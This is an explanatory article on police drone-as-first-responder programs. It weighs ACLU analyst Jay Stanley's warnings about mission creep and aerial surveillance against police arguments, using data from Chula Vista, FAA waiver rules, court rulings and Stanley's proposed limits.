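# Jay Stanley on police drones sent to 911 calls

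## How police drones answer 911 calls, and the case police make for them

Under a drone as first responder (DFR) program, police send a remotely flown camera drone to the location of a 911 call, often ahead of officers. Chula Vista, California, started the first such program in the United States in 2018. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American police, fire and other public safety agencies had obtained the federal permission these flights require, though not all had started a program. Supporters credit the drones with faster responses and fewer dangerous encounters between officers and the public. Civil liberties groups fear that cameras flown to emergencies will end up watching whole neighborhoods.

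Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst in the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), set out that fear in a July 2023 white paper, *Eye-in-the-Sky Policing Needs Strict Limits*. The paper builds on a 2011 ACLU report on police drones, whose recommendations Stanley still considered sound. The ACLU's list of his recent work includes several pieces on drones from July 2026. Abrams (2025) attached the full white paper to *Testimony in Opposition to Senate Bill 238*, in which the ACLU of Oregon opposed a bill to widen police drone use in the state.

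### One call in Chula Vista

In an ordinary police drone program, an officer drives to a scene with a drone in the trunk and launches it on arrival. A drone as first responder (DFR) program sends the drone ahead of the officer. According to the Chula Vista Police Department's September 2023 leaflet, *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*, the city keeps drones at permanent sites and launches them as soon as a call comes in, so that a camera is overhead before any officer arrives.

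A teleoperator at police headquarters listens to 911 calls live through software called Live911. Government Technology's *Drone Cops* describes the teleoperator as a sworn officer with field experience. The teleoperator can launch a drone without anyone else's approval, and the caller may still be talking to the dispatcher when it takes off. Officers on patrol can also ask for a drone. A San Diego Union-Tribune report from May 2026, republished as UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, describes the response to one 911 call. A marker appeared on a map at the caller's location, and a drone rose from the headquarters roof to between 200 and 300 feet.

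The drone then flies to the scene beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning the operator cannot see it directly, and can travel up to three miles from its launch site. On arrival, the teleoperator zooms in and describes the scene to officers by radio, while the video streams to their phones and car computers. Officers can use what they see to choose another route, ask for special equipment or hold back from a dangerous person. Sometimes they do not go at all. The teleoperator can phone the caller, ask questions and close the call from the desk. Government Technology found that this happens most often with disturbances, suspicious persons and welfare checks.

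The Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* page dates the first of these flights to October 22, 2018, while Stanley's paper gives 2019. The department's date is better supported, because a press release from Cape (2019), the company whose software the department used to fly the drones, reported 282 flights since a launch in October 2018. Stanley may have been thinking of May 2019, when the department first received permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Until then, its drones had flown within about a mile of headquarters. A second launch site, added in August 2019, extended coverage to the western third of the city, which produces about 70 percent of priority calls. By November 2021, the drones could reach all of Chula Vista.

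Flight totals since then come from the department's own publications. *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (Chula Vista Police Department, 2020) lists about 2,500 calls. The department announced its 20,000th mission in July 2024 (Chula Vista Police Department, 2024) and reached its 25,000th on May 8, 2026 (Chula Vista Police Department, 2026).

| Date | Missions to date | Drone first on scene | Patrol dispatches avoided | Arrests assisted |
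|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 282 | not given | not given | 20 |
| 2020 | about 2,500 | not given | 589 | 322 |
| March 2022 | 10,000 | not given | not given | not given |
| July 2024 | 20,000 | 14,830 | 4,336 | 2,835 |
| May 2026 | 25,000 | 17,170 | 4,629 | 4,138 |

Chula Vista's drones spared a patrol dispatch on about 22 percent of missions up to the middle of 2024, but on only 293 of the next 5,000, or about 6 percent. This drop is easy to miss in the running totals. DroneXL (2026), a trade site that strongly favors these programs, credits the drones with clearing about one call in five without a patrol unit, which is roughly true of the program's whole history but far from true of its last two years. Drones also arrived first less often (47 percent of the later missions, against 74 percent before), and the number of missions fell from about 350 a month to about 230.

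The department's 2026 announcement includes no explanation. A policy change may be the reason. Sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that the department had cut back the kinds of calls it sends drones to, partly because of privacy concerns. Minor calls are the easiest for a drone to settle alone, so cutting them would lower the number of avoided dispatches. Over the same period, the share of missions that contributed to an arrest rose from 14 to 26 percent, which fits a shift toward more serious incidents. A change in how the department counts could produce the same pattern. But if the policy change is the reason, departments face a trade-off, because the more they confine drones to emergencies, the less patrol time the drones save.

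Chula Vista listed 46 drones in 2026, but the department's spokesman told the Union-Tribune that about seven are DFR aircraft and about ten are tactical drones that officers can check out. The rest are old machines that state law requires the department to keep reporting. According to UAS Vision, the whole inventory cost over $500,000, and the drone program costs $1.5 million a year in maintenance and personnel. The program has a lieutenant, a sergeant and two full-time pilots. One pilot flies from Monday to Thursday, 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., and the other covers weekends from 7 a.m. to midnight.

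The department's policy forbids using drones for general patrol or general surveillance. The department also publishes a map and a short stated reason for each flight, and Wired magazine later used those records in an analysis.

### The case police make

Police usually cite speed first. Dan Peak, Chula Vista's acting chief, points out that drones do not stop at traffic lights. The department's headline figure is an average response of 97 seconds, but this covers only the calls on which the drone beat patrol officers to the scene. The average for all missions was 110 seconds in July 2024. Government Technology drew a more useful comparison from the city's 2024 data on Priority One calls, the most urgent class. Drones took about three and a half minutes to respond, less than half the nearly eight minutes that patrol cars took. This drone time may be longer than the department's averages because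 the clock started at a different point and the set of calls was different.

Other cities report or expect similar results. In Oceanside, also in California, a pilot program halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026), and the department has since added two drones. Tucson's police and fire departments launched a joint program around the start of December 2026 and expect drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

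Early drone video is of little use unless someone can act on it. In one of the best examples, in October 2023, several people called 911 about a burning car beside a freeway near Chula Vista but gave the wrong location. A sergeant listening through Live911 sent officers anyway, and the drone's teleoperator found the car from the air and directed them to it. They pulled the driver out seconds before fire engulfed the car. Without the drone, they probably would not have found it as quickly.

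Police also argue that drones help short-staffed departments. Peak describes his department as the most understaffed in its region by officers per resident, and its spokesman says drones have brought it very close to response targets it had struggled to meet for twenty years. Supporters call the drone a "force multiplier" because one officer at a desk can look at a scene in minutes, and if nothing is wrong, no patrol car has to go. Keith Kauffman, who directs DFR strategy at Flock Safety, a company that sells the systems, says one person can run several drones at several locations (*Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, Karp, 2026).

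For most departments, that is still a sales pitch. The standard federal permission is based on one pilot per drone, and DroneXL reports that as of March 2026 only 14 agencies had permission for one pilot to fly several. Chula Vista's recent numbers also suggest modest savings, about 160 avoided dispatches a year since mid-2024. A supervisor can also use a drone to see that two cars are enough when five are on their way, but the published figures do not capture this benefit. Peak himself says that emergency calls still need a real officer on the scene.

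Civil libertarians find the police argument about force hardest to dismiss. Chula Vista's department traces part of its thinking to September 2016, when an officer in a nearby city fatally shot a man during a mental health call and days of protest followed. Officers who answer a 911 call usually know only what a frightened or mistaken caller has said, and they have little time to plan. The US Justice Department's policing office, the COPS Office, argues in *Chula Vista Police Department's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* that early video lets officers approach with a better plan and suitable resources. Before it had drones, Chula Vista sometimes sent plainclothes officers in unmarked cars to observe an incident before uniformed police stepped in.

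A 2019 incident has become the standard example. Callers reported a man waving a gun outside a busy taco restaurant at midday. The Marshall Project's *It's a Bird. It's a Plane. It's the Police* reports that a drone reached him in 84 seconds. The video showed him twirling the object, at times pointing it at himself, and then using it to light a cigarette. Before officers reached him, the teleoperator told them it was a novelty lighter shaped like a gun. A department official later said that without the drone, officers might have rushed in with limited information and shot the man when he turned around in fright with the lighter pointing toward them.

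Nobody can know whether they would have, but the incident shows how a drone can prevent a shooting, by correcting a false belief before armed officers act on it. Stanley takes the point seriously in his white paper, where he recounts the incident and notes that police regularly receive unreliable reports, including calls from racist residents about Black people doing ordinary things. He writes that supporters of the programs think a drone could establish that nothing is wrong and so spare someone a tense encounter. He also warns against making policy by anecdote, which is a concern here because departments choose which videos to publicize. Chula Vista's drones also go to much less serious calls, such as reports of loud music, and Stanley's own argument starts from those calls.

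### Federal permission and the spread of programs

Few departments copied Chula Vista in the first five years, largely because of aviation law. Police drones often fly as public aircraft under Part 91 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires pilots to "see and avoid" one another from inside their aircraft, something a drone pilot cannot do. The other common route, Part 107, normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. A department that wants an officer at a desk to fly a drone across a city therefore needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

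Under the older procedure in the FAA's *FR BVLOS 91.113 Waiver Guide*, an agency needed an existing flight certificate before it could apply for a waiver, and it had to submit a description of its planned operation with the application form. According to DroneXL, departments could spend months preparing the safety case.

In April 2025 the FAA replaced this with a much faster process. Its question-and-answer document, the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), sets out the steps. An agency emails the FAA and receives a checklist, a blank form and a sample letter. Because the FAA has already identified the main hazards and acceptable precautions, the agency no longer has to work them out from scratch. It can choose between two versions of the waiver:

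- The "shielded" version keeps the drone low, generally at or below 200 feet or close above buildings and other obstacles, where other aircraft seldom fly. About 87 percent of applicants take this route.
- The other version allows flight up to 400 feet for agencies with approved electronic systems that detect other aircraft. About 13 percent have them.

Both last 48 months and permit flights at night, and neither requires routine reports to the FAA. The agency advises departments that plan to send a drone to every call to consider fitting a parachute or using a model certified to fly over people, because not every call is a life-or-death emergency and a falling drone can injure someone.

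The first applications under the new process arrived on April 15, 2025, and the FAA approved several within two or three days. Karp, who dates the change to May, reports 410 approvals within two months. The fullest count comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a freedom of information request. Lipton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* that more than 1,000 agencies received waivers between April 2025 and February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 in the roughly seven years before that.

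Stanley's white paper counted "more than a dozen" cities and towns with DFR programs in July 2023. The records list about eighty times as many agencies, but they don't show that programs have grown that much, because they count agencies with permission to fly, including fire departments and other emergency services. An agency with a waiver may still lack a drone, a pilot or city council approval. The FAA doesn't issue a specific DFR waiver, since it regards DFR as a concept with no special flight rules. Some agencies on the new list may also have held older permissions, which the FAA no longer renews. As EFF points out, a waiver does show that a department was interested enough to get regulatory permission.

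Firm counts of running programs are harder to find, and the available figures come largely from vendors. Flock Safety told Karp in February 2026 that it had DFR contracts with 85 police departments. Its competitor Axon, which makes the Taser, estimated in a letter to shareholders that a DFR mission begins somewhere in the United States about every 30 seconds, which would come to roughly a million flights a year. Large cities including Los Angeles, New York, Denver, Las Vegas and San Francisco have started or announced programs. San Diego, next to Chula Vista, had none as of May 2026, although its police were assessing one. The police chief of nearby National City said the price was "a little on the high side." For most departments, permission is now easier to get than money and staff.

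The waiver system may soon matter less because the FAA is working on a general rule for BVLOS flight, Part 108. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the rule would let qualified operators make such flights routinely without a waiver for each case. The agency published its proposal in August 2025, almost a year late, and in January 2026 it reopened public comment on how drones and crewed aircraft should give way to each other. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July 10 and was still doing so on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline.

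In 2023, Stanley expected a rule of this kind to let police fly drones much more widely. The FAA had not yet proposed one, and only a handful of departments had obtained waivers. He noted that the waiver process was getting smoother, and the FAA later approved more than 1,000 agencies in about ten months through faster waivers, before the general rule was finished.

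## Stanley's argument that emergency flights lead to routine surveillance

Stanley expected departments to find more reasons to fly drones once flying became easier. In his white paper, he argues that a program built for emergencies makes police drones a familiar sight, that departments then find further uses for them, and that enough of these uses could add up to "the functional equivalent of a mass surveillance regime in the skies." Critics of police technology call it mission creep when a tool spreads from the serious uses that justified it to more ordinary ones. Stanley does not accuse any DFR program of mass surveillance in the paper.

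### From emergencies to patrols

Helicopters are expensive, which limits how many departments have them and how often they fly. In a statement published by Common Dreams (2011), Stanley called this expense a "natural limit" on aerial surveillance and predicted that cheap flying cameras would remove it. Drones cost much less, though departments still have to pay people to fly them. Chula Vista's annual drone budget of $1.5 million comes to between $500 and $600 for each of its recent missions. Much of that money pays staff whether or not a drone is flying, so one more flight costs little.

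Stanley argues, citing Chula Vista's flight list, that police had justified the drone program by its most serious uses and were already extending it to mundane ones. Some of the more than 14,000 flights the department had reported by July 2023 went to fires, accidents and gun violence. Many others went to domestic disputes, wellness checks, shoplifting and "suspicious persons." In the months before he wrote, the department had also sent drones to complaints about loud music, to a water leak and to a call about a ball bouncing off a garage.

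A month later, *The ACLU's Anti-Aircraft Fire* (2023), an editorial in the trade magazine Police Magazine, objected to Stanley's list of "less serious" calls. It argued that people in a domestic dispute can turn on the officers who arrive, a welfare check can be the pretext for an ambush, and a mental health call can escalate quickly. It added that officers also have to answer nuisance calls, which a drone can clear faster. The editorial is right that some of the calls on Stanley's list are dangerous. But it does little to weaken his prediction, because a department with a sensible reason to send a drone to a noise complaint will probably send one.

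After that, in Stanley's account, familiarity with the flights leads to wider use. A department might follow a reported shoplifter around the city because no officer is free to make the arrest. It might then check places where it expects crime, and later patrol a neighborhood because software predicts trouble there or wealthy residents ask for it. Eventually it might patrol the whole city, on the reasoning that more surveillance solves more crimes. Each use sounds reasonable after the previous one, but the grounds for watching any particular person get weaker. Police have a report about the shoplifter but no reason to suspect most of the people under a neighborhood patrol, and watching people without such a reason is what Stanley means by suspicionless surveillance.

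Most police officials say they have no plans to use drones for routine surveillance. Stanley toured Chula Vista's operation in May 2023, found the staff open, and believed them when they said they did not want to use drones that way. His argument doesn't assume that police are acting in bad faith. The people who make a promise may not be the ones who later decide how to use the drones, and other departments can copy the technology without the same restraint.

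Stanley had described an older case in Reason's *Government Eyes In the Sky*. Congress let US Customs and Border Protection fly large drones at the border. Without anyone having to lie to Congress, the agency flew nearly 700 missions for other agencies between 2010 and 2012, including some to investigate fishing violations and find missing cows.

By July 2023 Stanley could also cite a few early signs of routine surveillance by local police. Beverly Hills had begun flying drones on routine patrols, the first American city he knew of to do so. A Santa Monica officer had told a reporter that drones might make a "periodic check" of a parking structure with frequent vehicle burglaries. Police in Omaha and in Elizabeth, New Jersey, had flown drones over protests, a subject Stanley returned to in the ACLU's *Curbs Needed On Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (2024).

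These examples show that some departments take the later steps. They are weaker evidence that answering 911 calls led departments to take them, since a city could start drone patrols without having had an emergency program. Santa Monica supports Stanley's argument better than Beverly Hills does, because Santa Monica police were trying out drones as first responders at the time.

By 2026, Stanley was saying that mission creep was already under way. In June, Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, called police drone use "extremely narrow and precise." According to The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026), Stanley replied on October 30 that this was "just not accurate," citing patrols and flights over protests and rallies. Skydio's own account of Oklahoma City's program includes extra monitoring of the state fair.

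Lipton and Hussain (2026) found in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that after only two years of regular use, the department's drone flights had outpaced its written policy. Chula Vista, however, cut back the kinds of calls that get a drone, so this expansion is not inevitable. But Chula Vista's program is the oldest in the country and one of the most closely watched, and police departments with newer programs may feel less pressure to limit flights.

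### What the Baltimore ruling leaves open

Stanley's last step, watching a whole city, has already happened once, with piloted planes. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly camera planes over the city for a six-month trial. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the cameras took one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles. They recorded around 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a single pixel, but analysts could start at a crime scene and trace people and cars backward and forward in time.

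Local activists sued with the ACLU's help, and the federal appeals court ruled for them eight to seven. It held that looking up this data was a Fourth Amendment search that required a warrant. The judges relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about cell phone location records, which distinguishes short-term tracking from prolonged tracking that exposes a person's habits. The images were blurry, but a dot that leaves the same house every morning is easy to identify. The court ruled against the program despite the gaps at night and the many tracks that lasted only a few hours.

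The case also supports Stanley's point about good faith. The city had promised to keep images for only 45 days. The Fourth Circuit cites an outside audit that found the program kept everything indefinitely during its first three months because of technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the system. The police commissioner had said he was skeptical of the idea two months before he announced the program's return. When the city argued that the current mayor would never restart the flights, the court answered that "office holders are fungible and policy positions change."

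Stanley takes the ruling to mean that mass, suspicionless aerial surveillance violates the Constitution. A closely divided decision from a court that covers only five states is limited support for so broad a claim, and it supports his case against DFR flights even less. The judges accepted that an officer may tail someone for a time. They distinguished earlier cases that had allowed flyovers on the ground that each involved "some discrete operation surveilling individual targets." A drone flying to one address looks more like those flyovers than like Baltimore's planes.

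The harder case is a department that stores video from thousands of short flights and can search it for a person or a car. The court was concerned about a database for looking back over everyone's movements, and it did not need to decide how many scattered recordings would amount to such a database.

Other courts have not settled the matter either. Karp reports that Michigan's Supreme Court let a township use drone photographs of a couple's property in a civil case but declined to say whether the flight was an unreasonable search. In Sonoma County, California, residents sued in 2025 over drones that code inspectors flew above fenced yards and hot tubs. In a July 2026 article for the ACLU, Stanley wrote that a police drone hovering in a suburban backyard outside a second-story window would pretty clearly be unconstitutional. He was less sure about dense cities, where neighbors can already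 see into one another's windows.

### What watching does to people

Stanley thinks even lawful flights can do harm through what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or conduct because they think someone may be watching. His white paper compares a drone overhead to a police car driving close behind. A man teaching his son wrestling moves in the yard might wonder whether the moves look like a fight, and parents might worry that their children's toy gun will bring a SWAT team.

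The wrestling example illustrates a second problem, which is that a drone passing over thousands of yards will show police many odd-looking scenes that nobody reported, and each could lead to a visit from officers. Supporters say drones prevent tense encounters, as with the cigarette lighter in Chula Vista. Stanley thinks they could also create new ones, and he leaves open which effect would be larger.

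Stanley cites psychologists and people who have lived under totalitarian governments as evidence of the chilling effect. That evidence concerns constant surveillance, often by states that punished dissent, so it may not apply to a city whose drones make a few flights a day.

His account of how the harm occurs has also changed. In a Wall Street Journal article, Stanley (2023) imagined someone on a stoop who notices a drone and asks, "Do I look suspicious?" Three years later, after watching leaked videos from San Francisco's police drones, he was struck that nobody in them ever looked up. A helicopter is loud enough for people to notice. In the ACLU article, he writes that through most of history people could generally see whoever could see them, but that drones let police watch people without their knowledge.

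This makes the surveillance more troubling but the chilling effect harder to establish, since a person who never notices the drone has no reason to act differently at that moment. Stanley answers that people will eventually learn that such flights are routine and will then behave outdoors as if police were always watching. This prediction about public awareness is plausible, but the videos cannot test it.

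He also expects drones to fly first and most often over poor neighborhoods. His main evidence is Los Angeles, where low-income communities of color have lived under police helicopters for years and have found them physically and psychologically harmful. Some of that harm presumably comes from noise, most of which drones would avoid. The greater risk may be the kinds of offenses police use drones to find. EFF warns that after promoting drones for violent crime, police could end up using them against homelessness and low-level infractions that would not otherwise merit their time. Beverly Hills is an awkward example for this part of the argument, though it fits Stanley's separate prediction that wealthy residents will ask for patrols.

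### Software that watches the video

A department can record far more video than its staff can watch. Stanley started from this limit in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), a report on AI and cameras published four years before the white paper. He wrote that collecting video had become cheap while monitoring it remained expensive. He cited Justice Department experts who found that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching screens. Most recorded video therefore went unwatched, and people could reasonably assume that nobody would study their ordinary movements.

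Video analytics, software that searches or interprets video without a person watching it, removes that protection. In 2019, companies were already selling products that they said could spot loiterers and abandoned objects and note people's clothing, age and sex. Recognizing the same pedestrian on two cameras was still hard for computers. Stanley expected rapid progress and compared the coming change to water freezing, in which a small further drop in temperature produces something different in kind. In *Computers and Video Surveillance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) connected the report to drones. He wrote that their cameras could effectively watch an entire city while computers reviewed the footage without tiring or needing pay.

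The 2023 white paper applies this to DFR programs. Stanley writes that police and their contractors will have a constant incentive to train AI on stored footage and to search it for violations of the law. A flight to a water leak may record hundreds of people along the way. Analytics adds this otherwise mostly harmless footage to a searchable record, and the footage from many short flights starts to resemble the kind of database that the Fourth Circuit objected to. Stanley would therefore bar all AI analysis of drone video.

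Much of the recent news about AI in police drones concerns a different use, steering. Ludwig (2026), in *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, reports that hundreds of local departments have waivers for drones that navigate with AI, which need not involve searching the video for anyone. Bry argues in Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, that autonomous flight could let programs grow without one operator for every drone.

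Steering software therefore makes more flights affordable, and analytics makes more of the resulting video usable. Progress in one also tends to help the other. Stanley pointed out in 2019 that a computer that can interpret its surroundings well enough to move a robot through them can also interpret much of what a surveillance camera records.

By 2026 police drones offered some of both:

- **License plates.** Karp reports that Flock Safety's drones often carry plate readers, which also record a car's make, color and details such as bumper stickers. The company feeds plate data into a nationwide database that connects more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies. It says it keeps the data for 30 days, a period that customers can have changed.
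- **Range.** IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* gives Skydio's figures for its X10 drone, which Los Angeles police fly. The company says the drone can detect a person from more than 8,000 feet, identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet and read a plate from 800 feet.
- **Automatic pursuit.** Bry has shown two operators controlling eight drones with Skydio's software, which tracked plates and followed people of interest on its own. This takes both kinds of AI, because the software has to keep recognizing its target in the video in order to steer after it.

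License plate reading comes closest to what Stanley feared, because it turns drone video into records that police can search later. The other features mostly help an operator during a flight. Searching old footage for people's behavior would go further. Whether a department does this depends as much on how long it keeps its video as on the software it buys.

### The battery objection

Police Magazine argues that Stanley's fear "pretty much falls apart" because small police drones fly for about 30 minutes on average, which makes them best for a quick look. It says the public confuses them with military drones that can circle for hours. Stanley says almost nothing about this, and his white paper mentions battery life only as something that departments should disclose.

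The magazine allows for one exception in passing, a department with "a bunch of drones or a bunch of batteries or both." How many drones that takes depends on how quickly each can return to the air. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes and spends 25 of them over its target, with the other five going to travel. To keep one drone overhead at all times, a department needs the length of a full cycle (flight plus recharging) divided by 25 minutes, rounded up:

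| Time on the ground between flights | Full cycle | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (battery swap) | 35 minutes | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 4 |
| 90 minutes | 120 minutes | 5 |

The ground times here are assumptions, and bad weather or repairs would raise the totals. Even so, many departments could field two to five drones, enough to watch one block or one suspect for a day with current batteries. Chula Vista has about seven DFR aircraft, and Police1's *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* (2026) puts the fleet in St. Petersburg, Florida, at 14.

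The number of pilots is the tighter limit. Federal rules usually require one pilot per drone, so keeping a drone in the air for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time pilots, and Chula Vista has two. Software like Skydio's could let one operator handle four aircraft, but few agencies have permission to fly that way.

The objection is much stronger against continuous watching of a whole city. DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026) reports a manufacturer's claim that three docking stations in a North Carolina county cover up to 200 square miles. That is the area the drones can reach, but each can see only a small part of it at once, whereas one of Baltimore's cameras took in 32 square miles every second. Matching that coverage with small drones would take an enormous fleet.

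Most of the uses Stanley predicts need only short flights. A half-hour flight is long enough to follow a shoplifter, check a parking structure or pass over a neighborhood, and a department can repeat it the next day.

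## The limits Stanley recommended

Stanley would let police use drones, with limits that mainly concern why they fly them and what they do with the video. In his white paper, he accepts flights to specific emergencies, photography of crashes and crime scenes, and flights in a confined situation where police have "specific and articulable grounds" to expect evidence of a crime. If a flight would intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, for example by looking into a home, he wants police to get a warrant first. He opposes all routine, suspicionless or mass surveillance.

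DFR programs fall in between, because many 911 calls are not emergencies. Stanley plainly accepts sending a drone to a shooting, but sending one to a loud party comes closer to a patrol. In 2023 he thought it was too early to judge the programs, and he advised communities to hold off on new ones until they knew more about how the existing ones turned out. Some of his colleagues go further and support banning police drones outright, including the ACLU's California affiliates, according to the organization's 2024 paper on public gatherings.

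### The advice to wait

The most detailed reply is Life Safety Alliance's *A Response to the Concerns of Civil Liberties Groups* (2025), written with a policing center at Rutgers University and a consortium of police trainers. It grants that the ACLU raises valid questions but calls most of the concerns speculative. It finds no widespread privacy violations and few lawsuits or complaints in more than a decade of police drone use.

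That record is less reassuring than it seems, because someone who never notices a drone has no reason to complain or sue. Another point in the reply is that judges can throw out video that police obtained illegally. But this mostly helps people who face charges, and Stanley is mainly worried about everyone else the drones film.

The reply lists 27 examples of the benefits. In one, a drone found a missing 86-year-old man in 17 minutes, and in another, it trapped an art thief on a gallery roof with stolen works by Picasso and Warhol. Most involve searches, rescues or known suspects, uses Stanley already accepts. The reply accuses him of making policy by anecdote, but its own list has the same weakness. Its best figure comes from Elizabeth, New Jersey, where drones cleared 21 percent of the 1,400 calls they answered as first responders in 2022. This is good evidence that drones save police time,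 but it doesn't show what else the cameras recorded.

Stanley wanted to wait for evidence, which is still thin. *Drone as First Responder* (Maftah, 2026), a review for UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center, looked at whether San Francisco police solved more crimes after they began flying drones. For robbery, assault and burglary, which drew many flights, the average yearly gain in the share of crimes solved rose from 3.3 percentage points to 3.9. For crimes with few or no flights, it rose from 1.2 points to 7.1. Maftah concludes that results were comparatively worse for the crimes with many flights.

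However, that result depends on arson, where the share solved jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 percent in a year. Without arson, the average gain for the comparison crimes falls from about 2.6 points to 1.7 for the remaining two, rape and larceny, and the crimes with many flights show the larger gain. Maftah cautions that the figures cannot show what drones caused, and they are too unstable to support either side.

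Matthew Silver, a lawyer quoted in the Life Safety Alliance reply, calls the ACLU's advice "overly cautious" and says a tightly drafted policy would take care of mission creep. Stanley also favors tight policies, but he wants to see how programs work before more cities start them. The weak point in his advice is that he never says what results would be good enough to end the wait, so a city following it could wait indefinitely.

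Matt Sloane, whose company Skyfire Consulting helps agencies set up drone programs, phoned Stanley to discuss the paper. In *ACLU Calls for Strict Limits on Police Drones*, Sloane (2023) describes Stanley as more positive about police drones than expected. Stanley repeated his worry that later programs might be less careful than the 10 to 15 then running. Sloane later told the Life Safety Alliance that he shared this concern but thought local governments could deal with bad practices without delaying the programs.

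Many communities did not wait, so Stanley's rules for existing programs now matter more than his advice against new ones.

### Rules for existing programs

Stanley first asks whether residents know about a program and have agreed to it. If a department buys drones and explains them later, the public debates equipment the city already owns. He wants a city council or other legislature to vote on the program and give its limits legal force. A new police chief could not then remove those limits by rewriting an internal policy.

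Stanley recommended limiting flights to the most serious emergencies. He doubts that drones help much with everyday calls, and every flight sends a police camera across town. The white paper does not list which calls qualify. Sloane writes that in their conversation Stanley named fires, car accidents and gun violence as clear cases but was less enthusiastic about domestic disputes, suspicious activity and wellness checks. A city would still have to decide how dispatchers should tell the serious calls from the rest.

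Stanley also wants departments to publish the time, purpose, destination and exact route of every flight. As an example of abuse, he cites a New York police helicopter crew that was flying over a bicycle protest in 2004 and turned its night vision camera on a couple on a dark rooftop balcony. A public flight record could discourage such misuse, provided someone audits it.

In 2023, Stanley found only two departments that published these records, Chula Vista and Hemet, both in California. Only a handful of the dozen or so others he reviewed had posted their drone policies. Sloane, writing the same day the paper came out, said most programs had made significant efforts to release all the data they could. Stanley's count is the better evidence because he checked what each department published.

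Publishing exact destinations can itself reduce privacy, because a map can show neighbors which house had a mental health call. The white paper does not discuss this problem. Sloane suggests anonymized flight paths, which would protect callers but make it harder for outsiders to check where a drone went.

Stanley says departments should also disclose what equipment their drones carry, because it can include night vision, radar, chemical sensors and tools that track cell phones. He also wants independent evaluations, because police departments tend to "trumpet their successes and bury their failures" and vendors make unproven claims. The evaluators would weigh any benefits against the price, noise, crash risk and loss of privacy.

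Stanley also thinks some of the video should be public. He worries mainly that a department could hide footage of a police shooting by saying it belongs to an ongoing investigation. But much drone video shows people at their worst moments, such as during domestic violence, so he wants departments to limit access to it and delete it promptly. He would apply the ACLU's framework for police body cameras, which tries to balance public access with privacy.

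The remaining rules concern what drones record and who can use it:

- Drones should not record on the way to a call or back. Some departments record with the camera pointing forward instead of down, so that the operator can see the scene sooner. Stanley would prefer no recording at all, because most of the people along the route have nothing to do with the call.
- Police should share video only if they have reasonable suspicion that it is relevant to an investigation or trial, or that it shows a crime, a police use of force or an incident behind a complaint. They should keep it no longer than necessary and never run AI analytics on it.
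- Contracts should bind vendors to at least the same rules as the department, because a company may find profitable uses for the data that police would not.

Sloane had doubts about the first of these limits, since video helps an operator steer a drone that is out of sight. But an operator can watch live video without saving it, so Stanley's rule would not interfere with steering. Sloane also wondered whether drones should collect air quality readings and laser scans of their surroundings during their trips, much as Tesla's cars collect data. His suggestion is an example of how an emergency flight can come to serve a second purpose.

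### Protests and other gatherings

In the ACLU's March 2024 paper, Stanley wrote separate rules for public gatherings, largely because of the chilling effect drones have on protesters. He starts from a "steep presumption" against flying over protests or other gatherings. Some police already fly drones over very small gatherings. A resident of Asheville, North Carolina, complained of seeing a police drone over a discussion attended by about 20 people.

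For cities that allow such flights anyway, the paper sets five limits:

1. Police should document why an event needs a drone, considering its size, its political sensitivity, the views of the community and any solid evidence that violence is likely.
2. They should record only to gather evidence of specific crimes, and should record every use of force by officers. A San Antonio officer told a conference that his department already avoids recording when it monitors large crowds.
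3. They should not use video to identify peaceful participants or run analytics on it.
4. A fixed policy should decide which video becomes public, so that police cannot release only what flatters them. Footage of police force should come out, and footage of peaceful marchers should stay private.
5. Police flights should not keep journalists' drones away. In 2014, police in Ferguson, Missouri, asked for a no-fly zone over protests, and emails later showed that they wanted to keep news aircraft out.

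Silver objects that drones are sometimes appropriate at demonstrations. He says they spotted people carrying long guns at the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Stanley's limits would probably have allowed that flight, because he says police may have reason to expect trouble when, for example, counter-protesters are highly antagonistic. His rules mainly exclude flights over events where police have no reason to expect trouble.

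### Oregon and the Chula Vista video case

In Oregon, the ACLU used Stanley's paper to defend existing legal limits. State law generally required police to have a warrant for drone surveillance, except in urgent situations. In 2025, an amendment to Senate Bill 238 proposed a much broader set of permitted uses, introduced by the words "including but not limited to."

Abrams told senators that the list limited nothing because of this wording, and that the change would differ little from repealing the existing rules. Abrams accepted the use of drones for search and rescue, consistent with how Stanley sorted flights, but also warned that the bill could conflict with state laws that restrict the sharing of personal data, at a time when the federal government was stepping up immigration enforcement.

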